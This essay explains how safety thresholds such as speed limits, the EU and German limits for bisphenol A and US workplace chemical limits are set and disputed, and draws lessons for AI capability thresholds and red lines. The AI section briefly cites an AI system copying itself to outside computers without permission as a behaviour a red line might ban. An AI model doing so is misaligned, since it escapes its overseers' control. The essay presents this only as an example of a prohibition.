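# How Scientific Safety Thresholds Are Set and Contested, and What This Means for AI Red Lines

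## The parts of a safety threshold

A safety threshold is a stated level of some quantity beyond which people treat a danger as unacceptable or must respond to it. Examples include the speed limit on a residential street, the highest concentration of a solvent that an employer may allow in workshop air, and the yearly dose of radiation that a nuclear plant may give its neighbours. Each number depends on choices about what to measure, how harm grows with it, how much harm to accept, how much to allow for uncertainty, and who decides these things. The public usually sees only the number, but disputes over it are often about one of these choices, so it helps to identify which one is in dispute.

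### A speed limit taken apart

Take a street with many pedestrians. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (2019) pooled 20 studies of crashes in which investigators had estimated how fast the vehicle was moving when it struck someone. The average risk of death rose with speed like this:

| Speed at impact | Pedestrian's risk of death |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5% |
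| 37 km/h | 10% |
| 59 km/h | 50% |
| 69 km/h | 75% |
| 80 km/h | 90% |

No speed on the curve separates safe crashes from deadly ones. Each extra kilometre per hour raises the odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) by 11% on average, so going from 30 to 31 km/h raises the risk from 5% to about 5.5%. Even where the curve is steepest, near 59 km/h, one more kilometre per hour adds less than three percentage points.

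Some dangers have a natural threshold, a point at which a system's behaviour changes sharply whether or not anyone has drawn a line there. A wet road that grips tyres at 1°C can be covered in ice at −1°C. A natural threshold gives people a physical reason to stop at roughly one place, though they must still decide how far short of it to stop, since they seldom know exactly where it lies. Where risk rises smoothly, they have to supply their own reason for setting the limit at one point rather than another.

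Suppose the council decides to accept at most a 5% chance of death when a car hits someone. The curve then gives an impact speed of 30 km/h. But drivers usually brake before they hit anything. Professor Jake Olivier assumed that a vehicle travelling at the limit slows by at least 25% before impact, according to his university's account of the research (UNSW, 2019). A car travelling at 40 km/h would then strike at no more than 30 km/h, so the council can set the limit at 40 km/h. Had it accepted a 10% chance, the same arithmetic would have given a limit of 49 km/h, which rounds to 50.

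People can dispute each step separately. A driver who never sees the child does not brake, and at the full 40 km/h the risk is about 13%. The curve is also open to doubt, because the meta-analysis found signs of publication bias, the tendency for some results to be published more readily than others. In German crash data reported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the risk reaches 10% at 56 km/h, not 37. Using that figure, a council that still accepts a 10% risk and still assumes drivers brake by a quarter would post a limit of 75 km/h instead of 50.

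A complete safety threshold has nine parts, several of which often go unwritten.

| Part | What it is | On the 40 km/h street |
|---|---|---|
| Control variable | The quantity that expresses the limit | Travelling speed |
| Evidence | What links the control variable to harm | Crash studies and an assumption about braking |
| Reference point | The observed level from which people calculate the limit | An impact at 30 km/h |
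| Safety margin | A deliberate distance between reference point and limit, because knowledge is incomplete | None |
| Risk tolerance | The probability and severity of harm that the decision-maker will accept | One death in twenty such crashes |
| Deciding body | Whoever sets the number and answers for it | The council |
| Test for a crossing | A way to tell that someone has passed the limit | A speed camera |
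| Required response | What must then happen | A fine |
| Rule for revision | Who may change the limit, and on what grounds | Often nobody has written one |

The entry for the safety margin may look odd, because a margin normally puts the limit on the cautious side of the reference point, while the allowance for braking raises the limit from 30 to 40. A council that distrusted the allowance could drop it and post a limit of 30.

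The control variable is also a compromise. Speed at impact kills the pedestrian, but a camera can only measure speed along the road, so the council regulates that and assumes a relationship between the two. The last rows of the table matter as much as the first, because if the police ignore every reading below 55, the working limit is 55 regardless of the posted one.

### What science can and cannot supply

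Science informs every row of that table. Epidemiologists fit the curve, engineers know how accurate the camera is, and economists can estimate whether fines slow drivers down. None of them can show that a 5% risk is acceptable and a 10% risk is not. Someone who prefers a limit of 50 km/h to one of 40 may accept every figure in the crash studies but give more weight to drivers' time.

Science can measure the risks that people already tolerate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which surveyed practice in several industries, reports that some regulators have done this by looking at the risks people accept when they drive. But using that behaviour as the standard for a different danger, which may fall on people who never chose it, is a further decision. The paper breaks the decision into three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much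 the cost of reducing a risk should count, and how cautious to be when these estimates are uncertain. Better data narrows the estimates but does not determine how much weight each consideration should get.

Research also cannot settle some questions of fact in practice. Weinberg (1972), in *Science and Trans-Science*, called these questions "trans-scientific" because they can be stated in the language of science but science cannot answer them. His best-known example is the effect of low-dose radiation on mutation in mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies then accepted for members of the public, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Detecting an increase that small directly, with 95% confidence, would require about eight billion mice.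 No finite experiment could prove the dose harmless, even if it found no effect. A finding of no effect therefore depends partly on how many animals the laboratory could afford to test.

Rare catastrophes raise the same difficulty. Engineers had combined the known failure rates of components to calculate that a reactor had about a one in ten million chance of a disastrous accident each year. Checking that figure by observation would require running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and nobody could prove that the calculation included every way a reactor could fail.

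With unlimited money and patience, scientists could in principle close gaps like these. Until they do, a safety margin is the usual way to deal with them. Weinberg distinguished such gaps from questions of value, which no experiment could answer. On the plan for a supersonic airliner, for example, he thought scientists could settle whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer, but that whether to build the aircraft was a political question.

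In practice the two kinds of judgment mix. The National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) gave American regulators the standard terms for separating them. Risk assessment means using the facts to describe the health effects of an exposure, and risk management means weighing the options and choosing one. The US Environmental Protection Agency says it adopted the distinction in 1984 (EPA, 2015). The Academy's committee recognised that assessment also involves policy choices. An assessor who knows what a chemical does at high doses must pick a mathematical model to estimate what it does at low ones, and the evidence often fits several models. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to write down the basis for each. It advised against moving assessors into a separate organisation, partly because doing so would not add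 to scientific knowledge.

### Arbitrariness, drift and capture

A limit is arbitrary when neither the evidence nor a stated value judgment gives a reason to choose it over other possible limits. If the reasons in the record of the decision would support half or twice the number equally well, the limit is arbitrary. A missing record is weaker evidence of arbitrariness, since officials sometimes have reasons they never write down.

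A threshold is not arbitrary merely because it rests on a judgment, provided the judgment is made openly. If the council publishes its reasoning (one death in twenty such crashes, and drivers who slow by a quarter when they brake), residents may find it callous or timid, but they can see why the sign reads 40 and not 60, and they know what to challenge. Choosing 40 over 41 is arbitrary, since only roundness favours it, but that does not undermine the choice of 40 over 60. The US Supreme Court made a similar point in *Dominion Hotel, Inc. v. Arizona* (1919), in which a hotel objected to a state labour law that treated railway restaurants differently from others. The court called drawing such lines "the constant business of the law" and held that where differences are of degree, a line is not discredited because some cases fall close to it, as some always will.

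Drift is a change in a limit or its meaning that neither new evidence about harm nor an openly stated change of values explains. It can be found by comparing successive versions of the limit with the evidence and reasons available at each date. A limit can drift even if its number stays the same. For example, if the police quietly stop fining speeding drivers who stay under 55, the speed limit has drifted. If a council raises the limit because of better crash data, or because voters have openly decided to favour motorists, the limit has not drifted, even if the new one is bad.

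A limit that never changes can fail as badly, so a threshold needs a rule for revising it. The National Academy of Sciences' committee found that American agencies had not updated their traditional method as knowledge advanced. The method applied a safety factor to a dose with no observed effect, and agencies were using it even for health effects for which nobody could demonstrate a harmless dose other than zero. Speed limits can also become outdated. IIHS notes that researchers have recalculated the curve for pedestrians over several decades as vehicle design and the mix of vehicles on the road have changed. A council that relies on an old curve may be too strict or too lax and cannot tell which.

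A limit is captured when the parties it is meant to restrain control it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people allege capture far more often than they prove it, and they set a demanding standard of proof. An accuser should give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry gained is not enough, because it might have gained by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves everyone.

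Two of their examples show how much this standard excludes. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the federal railway commission, because the commission would eventually adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only that one interested observer expected capture. A century later the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped pressing for changes to the American limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He inferred that they liked the obstacle it posed to newcomers. He may be right, but an unchanging rule can also reflect inertia, the difficulty of getting changes through a legislature, or public support.

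Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree, so a rule that industry has shifted in its favor may still leave the public better off than no rule. Their test fits badly when the restrained party wrote the limit itself, as is common in AI, because there is no earlier, public-minded version from which the limit could have shifted. That party's control is then clear from the start, and the remaining question is whether the limit differs from one that would serve the public interest.

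### Three older cases

Chemical exposure limits cap the amount of a substance in the air workers breathe, typically in milligrams per cubic metre. They have the longest record of the three, and the companies subject to them often held much of the evidence.

The 2°C target, which governments wrote into the 2015 Paris Agreement, is a limit on the rise in average global temperature since pre-industrial times. It reduces many harms that grow at different rates to a single number for diplomacy.

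In 2009, a group of scientists proposed the planetary boundaries, which are limits for nine processes that affect the Earth's stability, including climate change and species loss. The scientists had no mandate from any government to set these limits, and researchers have revised several of them since.

### The terms used for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. So far, the companies that build these models have set most of the limits on them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. A developer does this in a safety framework, a published policy that states its capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them.

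A capability threshold is a described ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt once an AI model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Developers could have chosen other control variables. A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, which are easy to measure but a poor guide to what the model can do. A threshold stated as a probability and severity of harm would come closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate those figures reliably for AI. According to the Forum, ability has become the most common choice because it lies between the two. Similarly, the council regulates travelling speed on the street because it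 can't measure the speed of a crash before it happens. Abilities are harder to measure than speed because they are described in words, and the Forum's open questions include how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

A red line is a complete prohibition on a use, behaviour or capability of AI. A ban on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons would be a red line on a use, and a ban on systems that copy themselves to outside computers without permission would be a red line on a behaviour. A developer whose system reaches a capability threshold may usually carry on once it has added the required safeguards, but a red line allows no such exception. Even so, a red line needs a control variable and a risk tolerance. For self-copying, someone must specify which test would show that a system can do it, how many successes in how many attempts would count, and how large a chance of missing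 the ability is acceptable.

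## How a chemical exposure limit is calculated

Nobody may feed people a suspected poison until some of them fall ill, so toxicologists seldom have a curve like the one for pedestrians. They dose animals instead, find a level at which the animals seem unharmed, and divide it by a number that allows for what they do not know:

limit = reference point ÷ (first uncertainty factor × second uncertainty factor × ...)

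For chemicals in food, the result is a tolerable daily intake, the amount per kilogram of body weight that a person can consume every day for life without appreciable harm. Regulators use similar reasoning to set workplace limits for chemicals in the air. They treat some carcinogens separately because they assume that no dose is safe.

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a useful case because its limit has changed so much. Manufacturers make polycarbonate bottles and the linings of food cans from it, and small amounts pass into food and drink. Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, recount how the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, arrived at its first limit in 2006. In studies of several generations of rodents, EFSA found no adverse effect at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. It divided that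 dose by 100:

5 mg/kg ÷ 100 = 0.05 mg/kg, or 50 micrograms (µg) per kilogram per day

An adult weighing 70 kg could therefore take in 3.5 milligrams a day. The 5 milligrams is the reference point, and dividing it by 100 provides the safety margin.

Before doing any of this, assessors have to choose which harmful effect to base the limit on. They normally list every effect in the studies and choose the one that appears at the lowest dose, since a limit that prevents it should prevent the others too. For BPA in 2006, they used lower body, liver and kidney weights. A tumour is plainly harmful, but assessors have to judge whether a slightly lighter kidney or a shift in the mix of immune cells is harmful too. For BPA, that judgment later changed the limit by a factor of thousands.

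### Why a weak study gives a laxer limit

The 5 milligrams was a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose tested at which investigators detected no harmful effect. A NOAEL can only be one of the doses the laboratory chose to test, and it depends on how well the laboratory could detect harm.

Suppose a dose harms 10% of animals. The chance that a group of ten shows no harm at all is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. For a group of fifty, it is 0.5%. The small study is even more likely to miss the harm than the 35% figure suggests, because one sick animal could be a coincidence and investigators look for a statistically significant difference. If all ten untreated animals stay healthy, at least four of the ten treated ones must fall ill to pass the usual one-sided test at the 5% level. With this dose, that will happen only about once in eighty experiments.

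Suppose a laboratory tests doses of 1, 10 and 100 mg/kg, and 10 mg/kg harms a tenth of the animals. A large study detects this harm and reports a NOAEL of 1 mg/kg, while a small study misses it and reports 10 mg/kg. Dividing by 100 gives limits of 0.01 and 0.1 mg/kg, so the smaller study produces a limit ten times as high. Weinberg's eight billion mice are an extreme example of how many animals it can take to detect a harm.

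Crump (1984), in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, pointed out this tendency and added that toxicologists had no general rules for defining a no-effect level. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, report that some NOAELs correspond to effects as large as 25%, so a NOAEL does not mean zero effect.

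Crump's alternative was the benchmark dose. The assessor picks a size of effect, such as harm in 10% of animals, then fits a curve to the results at all the doses and reads off the dose that produces that effect. The lower end of the confidence interval around that dose, called the BMDL, is the reference point. A study with few animals gives a wide interval and therefore a low BMDL, which makes the limit stricter. This gives anyone who wants a higher limit a reason to pay for a better study. The BMDL also does not have to be one of the tested doses, and it is tied to a stated size of effect.

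Assessors must still decide how large an effect to use as the benchmark, which curves to fit and which studies to use. Poor data can also push the BMDL far below the lowest dose tested, producing a limit that the experiment doesn't support. EFSA guarded against this in its later work on BPA by excluding any study whose BMDL was a tenth or less of the lowest dose tested.

### Where the hundred came from

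Lehman and Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed the factor of 100 in 1954, and a joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies adopted it four years later. According to Martin and colleagues, the committee wanted the factor to allow for differences between species, the small number of test animals compared with the number of people exposed, the variety of human diseases, the difficulty of estimating what people eat, and the possibility that additives might strengthen one another's effects. The committee did not specify how much of the factor was meant to cover each one.

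Dourson and Stara (1983) record a later suggestion to treat the factor of 100 as two factors of 10 multiplied together, one because people may be more sensitive than the test animals and one because some people are more sensitive than others. This explanation omitted the earlier allowance for mixtures of chemicals, although the factor stayed at 100. In 1981, an expert meeting on pesticides concluded that the possible interactions between chemicals were unlimited and data on them scarce, and it did not change its method.

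In the 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of ten again, into one part for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and another for how strongly the tissues react to it. Assessors could then replace one part with measurements for a particular chemical and keep the rest. But he conceded that his limited data would justify a factor of ten just for differences between species in absorption and removal, where his scheme gave a factor of four. He fitted the parts to the existing total so that adopting them "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

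The tenfold factor for differences between animals and people looks ample when the data come from dogs but marginal when they come from mice. Small animals burn more energy for their weight than people do and tend to clear chemicals faster. Scaling by energy use alone gives a factor of about 7 for mice, 4 for rats and 1.4 for dogs. These are typical values, so roughly half of all chemicals need a larger factor. For 37% of 61 cancer drugs, the dose that killed a tenth of the mice was more than ten times the highest dose patients could tolerate. The figure for dogs was 3%. Cancer drugs are a poor stand-in for food contaminants, however, since doctors usually inject them into people who are already very ill.

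The factor of ten for differences between people covers nearly all healthy adults. One estimate is that it fails to cover only 162 in a million. It is too small for some other groups. Protecting 99% of people who inherit a slow version of one liver enzyme can take a factor of 52, and Martin and colleagues found that the usual allowance is too small for about 30% of chemicals in the first two months of life. Estimates of the share of chemicals that need more than the combined factor of 100 range from under 5% to nearly 40%. Martin and colleagues calculate 15 to 20% for limits derived from rats, using the analysis they trust most. They conclude that 100 was never more than an adequate allowance, and that people who call it a worst case are mistaken.

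*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* argues that uncertainty factors are not arbitrary, because some subjects permit only approximation. That is a fair defence of dividing by roughly 100, but it gives no reason to prefer 100 to 50 or 200. The exact figure is therefore arbitrary in the sense used here, and it has lasted partly because so many other limits depend on it. In *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, which EFSA published in October 2026, Bennekou, Allende and colleagues keep the factor of 100 for chemicals without better data. They also ask EFSA to convene an international group to examine its basis, because changing it would need agreement well beyond Europe.

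### How EFSA cut the BPA limit 20,000-fold

EFSA replaced its 2006 limit for BPA with a temporary one of 4 µg/kg in 2015, and the European Commission asked it to review the limit again the following year. In the mouse experiment that came to matter most, from 2016, researchers gave pregnant and nursing mice drinking water with BPA at three doses, equivalent to 0.475, 4.75 and 47.5 µg/kg per day. They then examined the offspring's spleens and counted Th17 cells, immune cells that help fight fungal infections and contribute to inflammation. *Controversy on health‑based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) reports that in female offspring, Th17 cells made up about 1.2% of the cells counted in untreated mice, 2.1% at the middle dose and 3.2% at the highest.

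EFSA chose a 40% rise in these cells as its benchmark, based on the natural variation among healthy people. The BMDL came to 0.53 µg/kg, or 530 nanograms (ng) per kg. The NOAEL from the same study was 0.475 µg/kg, so the choice of method made little difference here.

EFSA then multiplied the mouse dose by 0.0155 to get an equivalent human dose of 8.2 ng/kg, because the same dose leaves far more BPA circulating in a person's blood than in a mouse's. It divided this by 50, the product of three factors: 2.5 for remaining differences between mice and people, 10 for differences among people, and 2 because some other effect might begin at a still lower dose. EFSA's experts put the chance of such an effect at 57 to 73% on average, but they disagreed substantially. EFSA rounded the result, 0.164, to 0.2 ng/kg.

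The UK Committee on Toxicity's *Supplementary statement to the COT's position paper on bisphenol A (BPA)* (2026) sets out the 2015 and 2023 calculations alongside the one that Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) made in 2023. With the 2006 limit added, and everything in µg per kilogram of body weight per day, they compare as follows:

| Limit | Harmful effect | Reference point in animals | Human equivalent | Divided by | Result |
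|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA 2006 | Lower body and organ weights, rodents | 5,000 | Not calculated | 100 | 50 |
| EFSA 2015 | Changed kidney weight, mice | 8,960 | 609 | 150 | 4 |
| EFSA 2023 | More Th17 cells, mice | 0.53 | 0.0082 | 50 | 0.0002 |
| BfR 2023 | Lower sperm count, rats | 26 and 50 (two studies) | A range of values | A range of values | 0.2 |

The limit fell 20,000-fold from 2015 to 2023, almost entirely because the new limit was based on a different harmful effect. That change lowered the reference point in animals about 17,000-fold. The new conversion to human doses lowered the limit by another factor of four, while smaller uncertainty factors raised it by a factor of three.

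### Why Germany arrived at a value a thousand times higher

BfR reviewed the effects EFSA had singled out, using EFSA's evidence and some further studies. It rejected the effect on immune cells as a basis for the limit and relied on two rat studies of sperm count. One had a BMDL of 26 µg/kg, and the other had a NOAEL of 50 µg/kg, with the first clear effect at 500 µg/kg. BfR gave each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values, instead of multiplying single factors, and calculated the range of limits that followed. The Committee on Toxicity reports that BfR judged the resulting limit of 0.2 µg/kg to protect 99% of the population with 95% confidence, whereas the traditional hundredfold factor never had a stated risk tolerance.

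A rough calculation shows where the thousandfold gap comes from. Applying EFSA's method to BfR's 26 µg/kg, with EFSA's conversion factor for rats (0.1656) and its divisor of 50, gives a limit of about 86 ng/kg, some 500 times EFSA's unrounded figure. BfR's higher reference point accounts for a factor of about 49, and using the rat conversion instead of the mouse one accounts for about 11. The remaining factor of two comes from different treatments of uncertainty and EFSA's rounding.

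The first dispute is over whether an increase in Th17 cells is harmful. BfR objects that the healthy mice in the experiment showed no sign of illness, and that nobody has established whether these cells cause the diseases in which they are plentiful or merely accompany them. It also cites a large American study in which researchers dosed rats for up to two years, checked more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found no harm, even at doses 125 million times EFSA's limit. BPA can leach into medicines from their packaging, so the European Medicines Agency also had an interest in the limit, and it took a similar view. In a joint report with EFSA, EMA (2023) accepted that the cells had increased in mice but wanted direct evidence that the increase leads to disease.

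EFSA replied that it uses the World Health Organization's definition of harm, which does not require that a disease has developed, and that Th17 cells take part in psoriasis and some forms of asthma. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (Zoeller, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2023) defends this approach by comparing it to diabetes, where nobody would wait for eye damage before acting on high blood sugar. The analogy helps only if the marker predicts disease as reliably as blood sugar does, and that link is much weaker for Th17 cells and BPA. EFSA acknowledged that no one had worked out how much disease a given increase in Th17 cells leads to. But the American study is weaker evidence against EFSA than its size suggests, because it used another species and, as Zoeller and colleagues point out, never counted Th17 cells.

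The quality of the mouse experiment is also in doubt. BfR points out that the mice lived in polycarbonate cages, which are made from BPA, and ate feed that nobody had tested for BPA. Possible contamination makes the true doses uncertain, but it would not easily explain the difference between groups, because the untreated mice presumably lived in the same conditions. Leist and colleagues add that the raw data are unavailable and that no one has independently confirmed the result. EFSA, however, cited later mouse studies that showed the effect at similar doses, and the medicines agency did not dispute this.

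The conversion from mice to people may be the weakest step. According to BfR, EFSA relied on blood measurements from one or two mice over a single hour, although two other studies had followed enough animals for 24 hours and reached clearly different results. BfR estimates that this choice alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low.

Dropping the effect on immune cells would not bring EFSA close to the German value. Lambré and colleagues report that effects on egg follicles, sperm motility and uric acid had reference points no more than seven times higher than the one for immune cells. If EFSA had used the highest of these and kept everything else the same, its limit would have been a little over 1 ng/kg. The medicines agency rejected the follicle and sperm studies too, arguing that they did not test fertility and that rodents can compensate for less mobile sperm. So the two sides also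 disagree about how far to trust academic experiments that do not follow official test guidelines. Zoeller and colleagues think regulators rely too heavily on guideline studies, many of which manufacturers pay for. The medicines agency prefers them because their methods and records are standardised.

The German value also has weak points. In 2024, the US FDA reviewed four studies of BPA and sperm. It considered the two that found no effect methodologically strong and the two behind BfR's limit hard to compare with each other. By contrast, a 2022 experiment reported damage to the testes of young rats whose mothers had received only 0.4 µg/kg, far below either of BfR's reference points. The Committee on Toxicity wanted more data before relying on this experiment, partly because it was mainly about a different bisphenol.

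### What regulators did

Whether ordinary diets look dangerous depends on which limit is used. European adults took in roughly 100 to 400 ng/kg of BPA a day from food, according to estimates based on data from 2008 to 2012. That is 500 to 2,000 times EFSA's 2023 limit, close to BfR's 200 ng/kg, and well below the 4,000 ng/kg that EFSA allowed in 2015.

EU law requires EFSA to publish a joint account of any serious scientific disagreement it cannot resolve with such bodies, so the Commission received the objections along with the new limit. In December 2024 the EU banned BPA in materials that touch food. The ban took effect in January 2025 with an 18-month phase-out and also covers other bisphenols as a precaution.

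The FDA left its position unchanged in 2024 and still uses 5 mg/kg as its reference point, the dose EFSA started from in 2006. In its 2026 statement, the UK's Committee on Toxicity sided with BfR. It agreed that the old limit needed revising but did not think the immune findings were strong enough to support EFSA's figure, and it adopted 0.2 µg/kg. It also called for new measurements of what people consume, because its latest exposure data were more than a decade old.

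## How industry shaped workplace exposure limits

EFSA and BfR published the reasoning behind their limits for BPA, so outsiders could see where they disagreed. Limits on chemicals in workplace air have a less transparent history. In the United States, and in the many countries that copied its list, these limits began as advice from a private committee of volunteers who relied on manufacturers for much of their evidence.

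The committee belongs to the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). Industrial hygienists measure and control hazards at work. Despite its name, ACGIH has no formal tie to the government, but its first members worked for federal, state and local agencies. Arnold and Illies's *The TLV Journey* recounts that ACGIH set up the committee in 1941 because government offices had no common list of safe and unsafe concentrations. Since 1956 ACGIH has called its limits Threshold Limit Values, or TLVs. Its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines a TLV as a concentration that the committee believes "nearly all workers" could breathe every working day of their careers without harm to their health. Most TLVs are averages over an eight-hour day. ACGIH warns that they are not fine lines between safe and dangerous conditions and will not protect every worker.

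The early committee had not settled what a limit was for. In 1946 its chairman, William Fredrick, described three possibilities: the highest level that does not injure a worker, a fraction of that level, to leave a safety margin, or a level that also keeps the air free of unpleasant smoke and smells. Two years later the committee acknowledged that it was balancing health against the cost to industry.

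The committee also had little evidence to work from. *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents* (Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel, 2011) breaks down the sources of the 414 limits in place by 1968. Industrial experience, meaning reports of how exposed workers had fared, was the basis for 38% of them, animal experiments for 27%, analogy with similar chemicals for 24%, and tests on human volunteers for 11%. When the committee used a safety factor, it rarely recorded which one.

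### From advice to law

ACGIH expected trained hygienists to apply the TLVs with judgment and did not intend them for enforcement. But the federal government wrote the 1968 list into its rules for contractors. When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing federal standards without the hearings that a new rule would need. In 1971 OSHA adopted almost the whole list, so employers could be fined for exceeding its limits. West Germany, Britain, Japan and Sweden also built their lists on the TLVs.

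A high limit saved a manufacturer the cost of ventilation, and any official limit could help it in court. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, trace the legal use to 1935, when industrialists facing huge claims for lung disease planned a set of approved dust standards that would "act as a defense against personal injury suits". Companies later used threshold limit values (TLVs) this way, arguing that a sick worker's exposure had been below the TLV, that everyone had thought the TLV safe, and that nobody could therefore have foreseen the harm.

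### Letters, telephone calls and company drafts

Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, tried to measure how far the committee had depended on industry. They read ACGIH's published justification for every chemical on its 1986 list, just under 600 in all, and judged whether any unpublished company letters, reports or conversations it cited had been important in setting the limit. By their count, such communications were important for 89 substances and were the only documentation for another 15, a total of 104, or more than a sixth of the list. They conceded that other experts would have selected a slightly different set of substances. For 25 of the 89, ACGIH had named the person who supplied the information but not their employer.

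They then tried to obtain the originals but got far less than half. Dow Chemical, asked about 33 chemicals, sent nothing. The evidence they did find was often weak. ACGIH had cited observations in the rubber industry showing no harm from years of breathing zinc stearate dust, but B.F. Goodrich, the source, said nobody had carried out an organised study. For one iron compound, ACGIH reported that none of DuPont's six test rats had died. It did not mention that all six rats' testicles had shrunk, and DuPont may never have told ACGIH.

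Company employees also did much of the committee's drafting. From 1970 the committee took on toxicologists and hygienists from Dow and DuPont as consultants, and it often gave them primary responsibility for their own employers' products. A table in Castleman and Ziem's 1994 paper lists more than 40 Dow products assigned to one Dow toxicologist, Theodore Torkelson, and 20 DuPont products assigned to two DuPont employees. The full committee still had to approve each limit, but a single meeting could cover 20 or 30 substances, and members did not receive all the supporting studies beforehand.

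Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC, shows what this could lead to. In the mid-1960s the committee proposed cutting its limit from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50, largely because of animal tests that Torkelson had published. Company representatives told the chairman, the government toxicologist Herbert Stokinger, that 50 might be too low. At Torkelson's suggestion, the committee then postponed the cut to wait for more experience. As a result, 500 ppm became the legal limit. In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer, and that the gas caused similar tumours in animals at 50 ppm. OSHA imposed a limit of 1 ppm later that year. The industry met it and was soon growing again.

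The committee raised two limits for lead compounds in petrol even faster than it had lowered that one. In 1967 Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's leading medical expert, privately urged Stokinger to withdraw both limits, saying he would not expose a group of men to the levels they allowed. The committee kept them, said publicly that it was considering lowering them, and asked manufacturers for data. On 1 April 1968 a DuPont employee reported that when workers were exposed above the limits, the lead in their urine was no higher than the upper end of normal. Within two days the committee had decided to raise one limit by a third and double the other. No written version of the report survives, and Castleman and Ziem think it was made by telephone.

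The limit for arsenic fits the definition of drift. In 1948 the committee raised it fivefold and gave no reason at the time. That same year, British researchers published strong evidence of lung and skin cancer among workers at a factory that made an arsenic compound.

The count of 104 proves that the limits depended on company data, but not that they were too high. The limits had to be based on some data, and before 1971 companies held most of it, much as AI developers now hold most of the evidence about their own models. In 1969 Stokinger called the chemical industry's contribution "pathetic" because it shared too little. To find out whether the limits protected workers, someone had to compare them with evidence that outsiders could read.

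### What the cited studies showed

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, examined the studies the committee itself had cited. In the committee's 1976 documentation, 225 of 488 limits relied at least partly on human experience. Roach and Rappaport found about 80% of the published studies behind these limits and kept those that reported how much of the chemical people had breathed, how many people were studied and how many had suffered the effect the limit was meant to prevent. This left 158 groups of people and 70 substances. They repeated the exercise with the 1986 documentation, looking only at exposures at or below the limit.

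| | 1976 limits | 1986 limits |
|---|---|---|
| People affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| Groups in which nobody was affected | 11 | 13 |
| Groups in which everybody was affected | 8 | 3 |
| Variation in harm explained by exposure relative to the limit | 0.5% | 17% |
| Variation in limits explained by exposures in the cited studies | 26% | 61% |

The overall percentages combine widely varying results. For irritants, 93 of the 174 people exposed at or below the 1976 limits were affected. The 17% figure depends heavily on one group of 1,182 workers exposed to the explosive tetryl, of whom 4% were affected. Without them, the figure is 27%.

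The last two rows of the table are evidence of how the committee chose its limits. If it had set every limit by the same standard of health, exposure at half the limit should harm few people and exposure at five times the limit should harm many, whatever the chemical. But in the 1976 data, how far an exposure was above or below the limit had almost no relation to how many people it had harmed. The limits did follow the concentrations measured in the workplaces and laboratories of the cited studies, and were typically within a factor of two of the average. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits mostly reflected what the committee thought industry could achieve.

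The correlations alone do not establish that explanation, though it is plausible. Factories tend to control very poisonous chemicals more tightly than mild ones, so exposures and limits would rise and fall together even if the committee had cared only about health. The groups were small, with a median of about ten people, and the effects ranged from a sore throat to lung disease.

Their second test avoids most of these problems. For 28 substances, they compared the committee's stated purpose for the limit with the findings of the studies it cited. In 21 cases, a cited study had reported the kind of harm the committee wanted to prevent at exposures below the limit. The limit of 100 ppm for acetaldehyde was meant to prevent excessive eye irritation, but most of the 12 volunteers in the cited study had irritated eyes at 50 ppm, and several objected strenuously at 25 ppm. The limit for chlorine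 dioxide was meant to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but 7 of 12 workers exposed below it in the cited factory had slight bronchitis. Only five of the 28 limits clearly agreed with their evidence, and ACGIH later lowered three of those.

Neither result shows that companies dictated the limits, because a committee of honest officials who wanted achievable limits could have produced the same pattern. Stokinger openly defended such an approach in a 1968 paper, arguing that decades of industrial experience yielded "realistic" limits without the large safety factors that led to "wasteful over-engineering". But ACGIH presented its limits as ones that would protect nearly everyone. Feasibility can be a legitimate reason for a limit, but workers cannot object to the trade-off if they believe the limit reflects only their health.

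### The defence, and what ACGIH changed

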